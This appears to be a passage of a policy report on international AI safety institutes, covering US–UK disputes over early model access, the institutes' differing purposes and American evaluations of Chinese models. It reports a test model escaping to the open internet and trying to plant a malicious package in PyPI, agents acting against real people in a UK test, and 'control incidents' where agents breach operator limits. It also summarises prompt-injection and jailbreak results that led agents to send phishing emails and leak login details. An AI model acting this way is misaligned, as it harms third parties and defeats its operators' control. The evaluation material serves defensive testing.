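A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. A model that finds security flaws quickly is most dangerous to those who have not yet used it to fix their own systems. If American agencies find and fix the flaws first, a leak of the model, or of what a foreign tester discovered with it, will do less damage.

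Testing can also cause harm. Billon reports that in one badly configured test, Mythos 5 reached the open internet and tried to place a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of software. In July, agents in one of the UK institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. Each additional tester adds another chance of such a mistake, and a government might reasonably want to limit the number of testers until it understands the model.

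A short head start for American agencies would also do Britain little harm. If they tested a model for two weeks and the developer then gave the UK institute another two before release, British testers could still report flaws in time for the developer to fix them.

The handling of Mythos 5.1 did not follow this pattern. American organisations were already using the model on 1 September, so the UK institute was waiting while others had the model, rather than during a government review. Britain and the United States rely on much of the same software, and the same flaws could expose British hospitals or banks during the delay. The White House did not publish a deadline or say what a model had to do to pass, which leaves a partner unable to tell a delay from a refusal.

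Excluding the British testers could also weaken the review. They had found weaknesses in the safeguards of earlier Anthropic models, and the US center has a much smaller staff. American agencies could have protected their own systems while British testers worked on the safeguards, as long as both governments kept the results secret.

The official also argued that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. There is little sign of that policy in earlier events. Both the US government and the UK institute spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before it launched in June. Business Standard described the September request as a change in US policy, which seems to fit the record better. Concern for American systems would justify a short review with a clear end date, but not keeping an ally waiting indefinitely.

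### The host-country argument

In July 2026, before the dispute over Mythos 5.1, researchers from the University of Oxford warned Parliament that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced AI. They cited the June order as an example of how quickly a foreign decision could affect it, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Applied to the Network, the argument runs as follows:

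1. Most developers of frontier models fall under the authority of one government, that of the United States.
2. That government can delay or prevent foreign access to their models.
3. Every other member's testing of frontier models therefore depends on American consent.

The first premise is largely true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. Britain has no major developer of its own, as The Indian Express notes. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American. The EU has very few frontier laboratories. China also has strong developers, but it is not a member of the Network.

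The events of 2026 support the second premise. The US government issued a legal order in June and a request in September, and Anthropic complied with both. The request was not legally binding, but the company had recently seen the effects of an order.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion. A government that can block access to models may not do so for every model, and some testing does not need a developer's cooperation. GPT-6 Astra, open-weight models and the EU's legal powers are three different tests of the conclusion.

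#### GPT-6 Astra

The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. At about the same time, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing. Both were powerful models from American companies. If all foreign testing needed the US government's explicit permission, the government must have granted it for Astra and refused it for Mythos within days.

American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra before OpenAI sent it to the UK institute, which would fit the policy the US official described. Alternatively, the White House may not yet have made its request, or OpenAI may have had more freedom because it had not made the promises that Anthropic made in June. The available accounts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

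In any of these cases, Astra shows that the UK institute can test an American model before release as long as Washington does not object. This is a weaker condition than consent, because the institute does not have to ask for permission each time. But the institute may plan its work around a model and learn only at the last moment that the US government objects.

#### Open-weight models

An institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, so the conclusion is wrong for those models. The UK institute has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers.

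The AI Security Institute found that these two models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An institute that lost all access to closed models could still study roughly what the best of them could do about half a year earlier. It could improve its tests and warn its government about abilities that were becoming available to anyone.

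An institute that could test only open-weight models would have to wait for their publication, and it could not warn anyone about the newest abilities, which matter most in deciding whether to release a model. The UK institute measured the gap on cyber tasks, and it could be larger or smaller in biology. Open weights let the other members do a useful part of their work without relying on the United States, but they would still rely on it for work that requires early access to closed models.

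#### Models sold in Europe

The EU seems the most likely exception to this argument because it can demand access by law. But its powers apply only if the developer offers the model in the EU, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. An export order could keep any other model out of the EU too. The Commission would then have little power over the models that worried it most, despite its strong powers over those Europeans could buy.

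The Commission's powers could also conflict with American law. Suppose that a developer sells a model in Europe, the Commission demands access to test it, and the US government forbids the developer to let foreigners use it. The developer could obey the US order and risk a European fine, or withdraw the model from the European market. Withdrawal would probably be safer, since it would end the sales without breaking the US order. The EU would then lose the model and have little reason left to test it.

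The European market still gives the EU some leverage. A developer that earns a lot of money in Europe has a reason to ask Washington for an exception, and Washington may be more willing to listen to the developer than to a European official. The EU can also ask for information instead of a model. By October 2026 the Commission had sent questions about copyright or security risks to more than 30 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*. An order restricting the use of a model might not stop its developer from answering such questions, though the US government could try to restrict technical documents as well.

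The European commissioner for digital affairs, Henna Virkkunen, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She suspected that some claims of danger were marketing. A ban on sales is the most direct use of market power, but attackers outside Europe could still use the model against European networks, and ENISA would have no chance to study it first.

Some European governments want more than this. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that at a meeting of EU digital ministers on 1 December, the French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety was a matter for other parts of the world. Hungary had proposed requiring frontier AI laboratories to host independent evaluators. The EU could make this a condition of selling in Europe, but most of the laboratories are in the United States. The June order applied to foreign nationals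 on American soil, including Anthropic's own staff, so a similar order could stop a European evaluator from using a model even in the developer's offices.

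## What each government wants its institute for

Even close allies can want their institutes to address different risks and serve different national interests. In the September dispute over early testing, the White House wanted to protect American systems, while British testers wanted to check the safeguards and warn their own government.

An institute's purpose is separate from its legal authority. Suppose two institutes can ask developers for models but can't compel access, and a developer lets both test the same model for two weeks. One government wants to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and the other whether it treats job applicants unfairly. The institutes have equal powers, but neither will have evidence to check the other's findings. Conversely, the AI Office has far more power than the UK institute, yet both might want to know whether a model can break into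 a hospital's network.

### Four purposes

Most of what governments want from their institutes falls under four headings.

| Purpose | What it involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Protecting people from harm, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself | Korean law provides for a body to protect lives and property; the AI Office enforces duties to reduce systemic risks |
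| National security | Protecting the state and its infrastructure from attackers and rival powers | The US center tests cyber, biological and chemical risks; the UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Industrial competitiveness | Helping domestic companies compete abroad | The US center tracks competition with China and promotes American standards |
| Help for adopters | Helping organisations use AI | Japan's institute gives guidance on AI incidents; the US center works on barriers to adoption |

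The categories overlap. A cyberattack on a hospital threatens both patients and national infrastructure, and a company that knows how to handle an AI incident also protects its customers. Japan AISI wrote its incident guidance for policymakers and for senior managers and security teams at organisations that deploy AI. Foreign testers, though not the intended readers, could also use a good account of how AI systems fail in practice.

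Some members' purposes are less clear. France's emphasis on innovation suggests that competitiveness matters there too. The Australian, Canadian, Kenyan and Singaporean governments accept the Network's shared aims, but that is weak evidence of their priorities at home.

The United States made the clearest move towards emphasising innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, had expected that later institutes, especially in developing countries, might do this.

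### The British change from "safety" to "security"

The British government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025. The institute continued to test models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its other research, such as work on misbehaving models and society's resilience, fits the old name at least as well as the new one.

The new name puts more emphasis on attackers and hostile states than the old one, which suggested a concern with any serious harm to the public. Bias, employment and privacy are not among the institute's main research areas, but the renaming may not be the reason. In October 2024, before the renaming, Iyer reported criticism that the early institutes' narrow focus on safety was sidelining other harms.

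The institute has close links to the security services. Transformer reports that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and that its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute lacks legal powers, but these connections give it influence in government. They could also make some findings harder to share abroad, because intelligence agencies work more closely with some members of the Network than with others.

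### Two new American names

The US government changed its institute's tasks along with its name. Under President Biden, the AI Safety Institute worked to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together to discuss responsible development. On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted the center to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial AI systems secure. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as complaining that national security had served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

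The center still tests for some of the same dangers. According to its current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it is to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and signs of foreign influence, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. It remains the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested.

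Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the 2025 changes as recognition that innovation and security go together. That is a fair description of much of the testing, since a company is more likely to buy an AI system if it trusts its security. It does not cover the center's efforts to shape other countries' rules and markets. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the center's five focus areas:

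- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

The slides do not list public safety as a separate item, although secure deployment would help protect the public. They also include an instruction from the White House's AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI risk management framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and handling the risks of AI. Iyer notes that the framework influenced Japan's guidelines. If Japan keeps the older ideas, the two documents, which once had much in common, could diverge.

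The American center's second renaming changed much less. In autumn 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its current mission statement opens the same way as the earlier one, preserved on Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page, except that it uses the new name and replaces "AI" with "SI". The center's other tasks also closely follow the 2025 list.

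The center's new vocabulary could still easily confuse foreign partners about which systems a recommendation in a joint document covers. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every mental task, but in the center's documents, "SI systems" include existing chatbots and agents.

Some members of Congress think the Department of Commerce is the wrong department for the center. Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth, which could conflict with testing that delays a profitable model. Transformer reports that legislators have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy would probably emphasise scientific testing, War would emphasise military uses, and State would emphasise diplomacy.

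### Leadership, publications and the White House

The center has had little stable leadership under its new mission. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Associated Press reports that he was fired. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The center still had no permanent director in November.

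In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, describes the disagreement behind the decision. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to play a larger role in testing. Other officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving the center's powers. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, warned that overzealous testing, whoever was in charge of it, could slow the release of models.

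The center continued to publish some work. On 17 July NIST (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. On 16 October the center, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued guidance on incidents involving AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Neither publication assessed an American model, which would fit a halt aimed mainly at domestic developers. Another possible explanation is that officials relaxed the restriction.

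The White House also did not publish the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A foreign institute that wanted to align its tests with the American ones could not consult the framework.

Accounts of the center's relationship with the White House come mostly from unnamed officials. The news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and CNA relayed the report on 12 October. The three would answer to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The Information also reported that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be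 closer to decisions about AI.

The Associated Press reported a less formal arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two reports may describe the same plan at different stages, but neither shows who can now approve or change the center's findings.

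Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could make the center less independent. They feared officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objected to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter. He said this favoured secrecy and overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

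Others thought that working more closely with the White House could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The June export controls lend this view some support, since the center's tests seem to have had little influence on them. Staff working alongside the decision-makers might have had a better chance of being heard.

The center could become a less useful partner abroad even if it gains influence at home. As a civilian agency, it had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts cited by the Hindustan Times doubted that this would continue if security agencies gained more control. The September request to withhold new models from the UK institute also came from Cairncross's office. If Cairncross can decide what the center shares, British testers may need his approval to see its results.

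### Germany's choice between a narrow and a broad remit

Germany has no seat of its own in the Network, but in June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). Wählisch reports that the issue gained wider attention during a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos to attack the country's financial system. The institute will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with foreign partners on common standards. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it, and the government has yet to decide much of what the institute will do.

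Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants a research institute that concentrates on frontier models' threats to national security and "technological sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to avoid depending on foreign technology. It does not want the institute to become a regulator. Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a much broader remit that would include privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement.

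A narrow remit would suit a new institute with few specialists, since it would need many more to examine hiring software and medical systems as well. A narrow remit would also make the British and American bodies obvious partners.

The broader remit would cover decisions that affect people now, including those made with AI systems far less capable than Mythos. An unfair hiring tool can harm thousands of applicants without threatening national security. Other public bodies may already have the power to deal with such harms but might lack the technical skill to investigate them. The institute could supply that skill without becoming responsible for every decision about AI.

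Bitkom's version of a German institute might not make cooperation with the United States easier, because it would study technological sovereignty, while the US center is supposed to encourage other countries to adopt American AI. Even if the two agreed on how well a model writes malicious code, they could disagree about whether German banks should depend on it.

Wählisch also argues that the government must decide who acts on a serious finding. The candidates include the Federal Office for Information Security, the Federal Network Agency and the European AI Office. He recommends stable funding, transparent research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings, so that a new government cannot easily redirect the institute. The American experience supports this advice, although a determined parliament could still change the institute's remit.

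### Where purposes overlap

Serious misuse is the concern the members most clearly share. The US mission statement names cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the UK institute tests for all three. These threats could also count as systemic risks under EU law and as threats to lives and property under Korean law. The ten governments may not give them equal priority, but their institutes would have little reason to refuse to help measure them.

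AI agents that act outside their instructions are becoming another shared subject for the institutes. The October guidance from the US center and its partners covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed action and breaches its operator's limits. The agent is the source of the problem, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The guidance does not treat the agent as the cause if an attacker tricked it with hidden instructions. The UK institute had such an incident during its testing in July, so it and the US center have a practical reason to compare precautions.

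The UK and US institutes have less in common on political influence. The UK institute studies how AI could affect people's opinions, while the US center's mission statement covers only "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. Both could use the same experiment, in which volunteers discuss a political question with a model and researchers measure whether their views change. But the US center might have a mandate to run it only on foreign models, which would leave the UK institute with no American results for Claude or GPT to compare with its own.

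Bias, employment and privacy are harder subjects for the whole Network to work on together. The AI Office has more reason than most members to study them because it supervises some finished AI systems as well as models. A German institute with a broad mandate would also have more reason than most. The US center would probably be reluctant to endorse joint guidance on bias, given the instruction to remove diversity from NIST's framework. Interested members could still work on these subjects without the US center, since the Network does not require every member to join every project.

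Members with different purposes can also share a method, because they can measure a weakness without agreeing on why it matters. The US center tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in files or emails, with the aim of protecting companies that adopt AI. A British tester worried about critical infrastructure could use much of the same test.

The record since 2025 suggests that these differences mostly narrow the range of subjects on which the institutes cooperate. NIST's March slides list the UK institute among the center's memorandum partners, and memoranda of this type cover the confidential sharing of evaluation results. NIST also lists a joint project by the two bodies under the names they adopted in 2025, and it publicised the Network's guidance on evaluation. The center did this while its government wanted it to promote American technology and resist foreign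 regulation.

Competitiveness is the purpose most likely to turn members against each other, because they cannot all dominate international standards, whereas a better test for biological risks could benefit all of them. If the US center promoted a testing standard because it favoured American companies, the AI Office would have good reason to oppose it even if the science was sound. Technical staff could still work together on the measurements while their governments argued about which results should count as a pass.

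Differing purposes contributed to one clear breakdown in cooperation, when the White House asked developers in September to withhold models from the UK institute. It put the security of American systems ahead of early testing by an ally, but it could act on that preference only because the developers were American.

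## Testing the models of rival countries

Competition with other countries also influences what the US center tests. Since 2025 its official tasks have included evaluating AI models from countries that the American government regards as adversaries, which in practice has meant China. The center published at least five such evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026. Other members of the Network could repeat much of this work, since most of the models are open-weight, but they would be joining a project that the American government set up partly to promote its own industry.

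### How the task became official

The task dates from the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the center's new name in June 2025. In it, the department told the center to assess what American and rival countries' systems can do, how far adoption of foreign systems has spread, and how countries are competing in AI. Adoption is partly a commercial question. More downloads of a Chinese model do not make the model itself more dangerous, but they do increase the number of people a flaw could harm.

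The White House added a more specific instruction in its AI Action Plan the following month. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, the center should study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish evaluations "as appropriate". This instruction comes under a heading about free speech and American values. In a separate part of the plan on national security, the White House asked the center to look for backdoors and other weaknesses in adversaries' systems used in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy.

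The plan also gives a reason for testing that most of the center's partners could accept. Because the United States leads in AI, the dangers of its models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". Tests of Chinese models can show when those models pose the same dangers.

### Five evaluations of Chinese models

| Chinese model | Results published | American models used for comparison | Subjects |
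|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Ability, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Ability, censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mainly GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Ability, security, safeguards |
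| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | July 2026 | Leading closed models, not named in the main results | Cyber ability, safeguards |

The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025 covered the most subjects. The US center, then called CAISI, used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

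DeepSeek did much worse on security. The center gave the models simulated office work and hid malicious instructions in it. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. No standard test for censorship existed, so the center built its own, Tom's Hardware reported.

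The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the results would win support for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. The researchers were more careful, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that they called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

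Two months later the center tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics contests, by 93.1% to 91.8%. On politically sensitive questions, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

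In its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI (2026) summarised general ability in one number: the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The calculation comes from the theory of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. The center estimates these values from all the results together and converts them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That gap multiplies the odds by roughly 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has an even chance. The center then looked for the American model closest to DeepSeek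 V4 and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 matched American models only two months old. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which guards well against picking flattering ones, and gave equal weight to five subjects. A different weighting would have changed the result. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 scored between 96% and 97%, nearly matching GPT-5.5, but on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%.

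The results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of an American model released six months earlier. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It held out longer against tailored attacks than the other Chinese models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to help build a working exploit (a way of using a software flaw to attack a system) when the task had no obvious criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

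The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for the software behind the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), which noted that the institutes had not named those models. Without the names, it is hard for others to check the American results.

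### What a price comparison depends on

In 2025 the center reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, which surprised people who knew DeepSeek as the cheap option. Axios identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, a small model. Tom's Hardware wrote more broadly that "the U.S. AI models" cost around 35% less, but the center had compared DeepSeek's model with only one inexpensive American competitor, so the finding does not apply to the price of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

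The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows how such a ratio works. CAISI first excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. This left only GPT-5.4 mini. The rule is sensible for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, but it also removes the expensive American models that would make DeepSeek look cheap.

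The type of work matters as well. For a million tokens, DeepSeek charged $1.74 to read new text and $3.48 to write. GPT-5.4 mini charged $0.75 and $4.50. Suppose that both models read 100,000 tokens and write 10,000, as they might when summarising a long document:

- DeepSeek V4: 17.4 cents for reading and 3.5 cents for writing, or about 21 cents
- GPT-5.4 mini: 7.5 cents for reading and 4.5 cents for writing, or 12 cents.

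The American model costs about 43% less. If both instead read a question of 1,000 tokens and write 20,000 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek costs 7.1 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 9.1 cents, so DeepSeek is about 21% cheaper. In practice, one model may also need more tokens than the other for the same task. The center measured the actual cost of tasks that both models solved and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

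The UK institute compared the same DeepSeek model with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's large model of November 2025, because their cyber skills were similar. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek ($12.50 per task compared with $0.28). DeepSeek's prices seem to have fallen between the two studies. The UK institute estimated the cost of a run of 100 million tokens at $1.19. At the lowest rate in the American calculation, which was for text the model had already processed, the same run would have cost $1.45.

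These figures can all be accurate, but a reader who saw only the 35% from 2025 would have had a poor understanding of the market a year later. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists cost among the main reasons American companies adopt Chinese models and finds that the United States lacks a competitively priced open-weight alternative.

### The British study of open-weight models

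In July 2026 UK AISI published its own study of two of these models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Based on two sets of tests, the institute estimated that they trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber skill.

In the first set of tests, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were meant for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest for specialists with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In the second set, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and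 DeepSeek V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a less capable Anthropic model released seven months before it. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

American and British testers asked different questions. The center wanted to know how Chinese models compare with American ones. In 2025 it also asked whether the Chinese models spread propaganda and how many people used them. The UK institute wanted to know how long defenders have before anyone can use, without safeguards, the skills now found only in closed models. Its post, which does not mention China, describes the benefits of open-weight models at some length, including privacy and low cost, before discussing the risk that nobody can withdraw them after release.

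The difference in tone was much larger in 2025 than in 2026. The British post contains nothing like Lutnick's "adversary AI", but the center's GLM-5.2 assessment is about as dry as that post and lists both strengths and weaknesses. None of the three American evaluations from 2026 reports a censorship score.

Their methods were also more alike than their purposes. Both institutes switched to self-hosted or independently hosted copies of open-weight models instead of relying on the Chinese developers' own services. The center used the developers' recommended settings, including a prompt from Z.ai without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower in mathematics. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check that its copy was working properly. The UK institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and said it had probably underestimated them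 slightly.

The two bodies largely agreed when they measured the same thing. The American estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 covers five subjects, so it does not contradict the shorter British estimate, which covers cyber skill alone. Both bodies published a cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 and chose Opus 4.6 as the nearest equivalent, although the British network test suggested a longer lag. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the American testers ran their agents on Inspect, the British testing software. Their agreement is still good evidence that the center's competitive purpose did not distort its cyber estimate for GLM-5.2.

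It is less clear what Japan, Korea and the other members have done on their own. Their tests would add useful evidence, particularly on censorship. The center tested Kimi K2 Thinking in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and the model's answers varied so much by language that the results may not hold for Japanese, Korean or Swahili.

### Whether these tests harm cooperation

A critic could argue that the American evaluations damage the Network. The evaluations exist to help the United States compete with China, so readers abroad will discount the results. Partners who want a reputation for neutral measurement cannot endorse them, and the distrust may spread to the center's other work.

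Testing rival countries' models does serve a competitive purpose. The AI Action Plan also calls for American systems to spread worldwide, and MeriTalk reports that the administration ordered the first DeepSeek evaluation. Download statistics do little to protect anyone from an attack. The House committee's chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning because it was affordable and worked.

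But a test that serves competition can still find a danger. An agent that sends its user's password to a stranger is a problem in any country. The Huawei comparison is less convincing because it suggests deliberate hostile design, while the main findings in the five evaluations are mostly about weak safeguards and none is a backdoor. That does not rule out hidden behaviour, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss it.

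Weak safeguards also result partly from publishing the weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, from any country, can remove its refusals and cannot rely on the developer's filters. When the center compares GLM-5.2 with closed American models that have such filters switched on, the results combine the effect of the country of origin with that of open weights. Comparing Chinese models with American open-weight ones, such as gpt-oss, would separate these effects better. The center included gpt-oss in both of its 2025 evaluations, and doing so regularly would make its security findings more persuasive.

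Some readers will discount the results. When the Chinese news site Huxiu published a translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, its introduction told readers that the report did not represent objective fact. Those readers might well view a government evaluation the same way. People in Washington, by contrast, seem to discount results that favor their own side. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people there keep saying that China is catching up or may win. On her account, anxiety about losing the race influences them more than the scores do.

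Readers can still trust some parts of an evaluation more than others. Findings that go against a government's interest deserve more trust than those that support it, and the center has published several such findings. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its nearest American rival on most benchmarks and GLM-5.2 hard to hijack. Security scores also call for more caution than ability scores because, as NIST has pointed out, a model can resist known attacks but fail against new ones designed for it.

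The center's results would gain more credibility from other institutes repeating its tests than from a change of tone. Another institute can download GLM-5.2 and run the public benchmarks itself, but not the private ones, which include PortBench and the center's tests of hijacking and biological safeguards. Some of this secrecy is justified, but the center could give trusted partners the questions in confidence, so they could confirm the results without publishing anything dangerous.

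Partner institutes can sometimes co-sign assessments of a rival country's models, as the UK institute did for Kimi K3. That assessment was narrow, covering cyber skill and safeguards but not censorship, price or market share. British testers could therefore endorse every number in it without endorsing American trade policy.

Even this might be difficult for other members. A government that wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing may not want to sign a comparison of "U.S." and "PRC" models, whatever it measures. If the AI Office publicly endorsed a finding that a Chinese model's safeguards were weak, and later opened a case against the developer, the company could argue that the office had prejudged the case. Comparing open with closed models, as the UK institute did, would avoid the diplomatic problem and use nearly the same data.

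Chinese models are unusually well suited to joint work because nobody needs permission to test a model whose weights are public. All ten members could work on the same copy, and a small institute could check a large one's results. But the center ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, so a member with little money might have to borrow time on a partner's machines.

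Short deadlines could become a bigger obstacle to cooperation than politics. According to Huxiu, the Washington think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and to coordinate a response with allies. The British and American testers spent seven days testing Kimi K3. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and its hosting setup limited which tests they could run, so they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber skill on a single benchmark. A three-day deadline would leave time for automated tests but hardly any for a partner to repeat them before the US government published the result.

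## What the members have managed to do together

All ten members of the Network have exchanged testing methods, endorsed shared guidance, and run joint tests on publicly available models. Only the United Kingdom and the United States are publicly known to have tested unreleased models together. There is no public sign that the Network as a whole has circulated a developer's confidential results or acted jointly on a dangerous finding.

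### A ladder of joint work

These activities differ in how much they require of each participant, so they form a rough ladder.

| Rung | What every participant needs | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange methods | Someone who understands the methods; a subject of common interest | All ten members |
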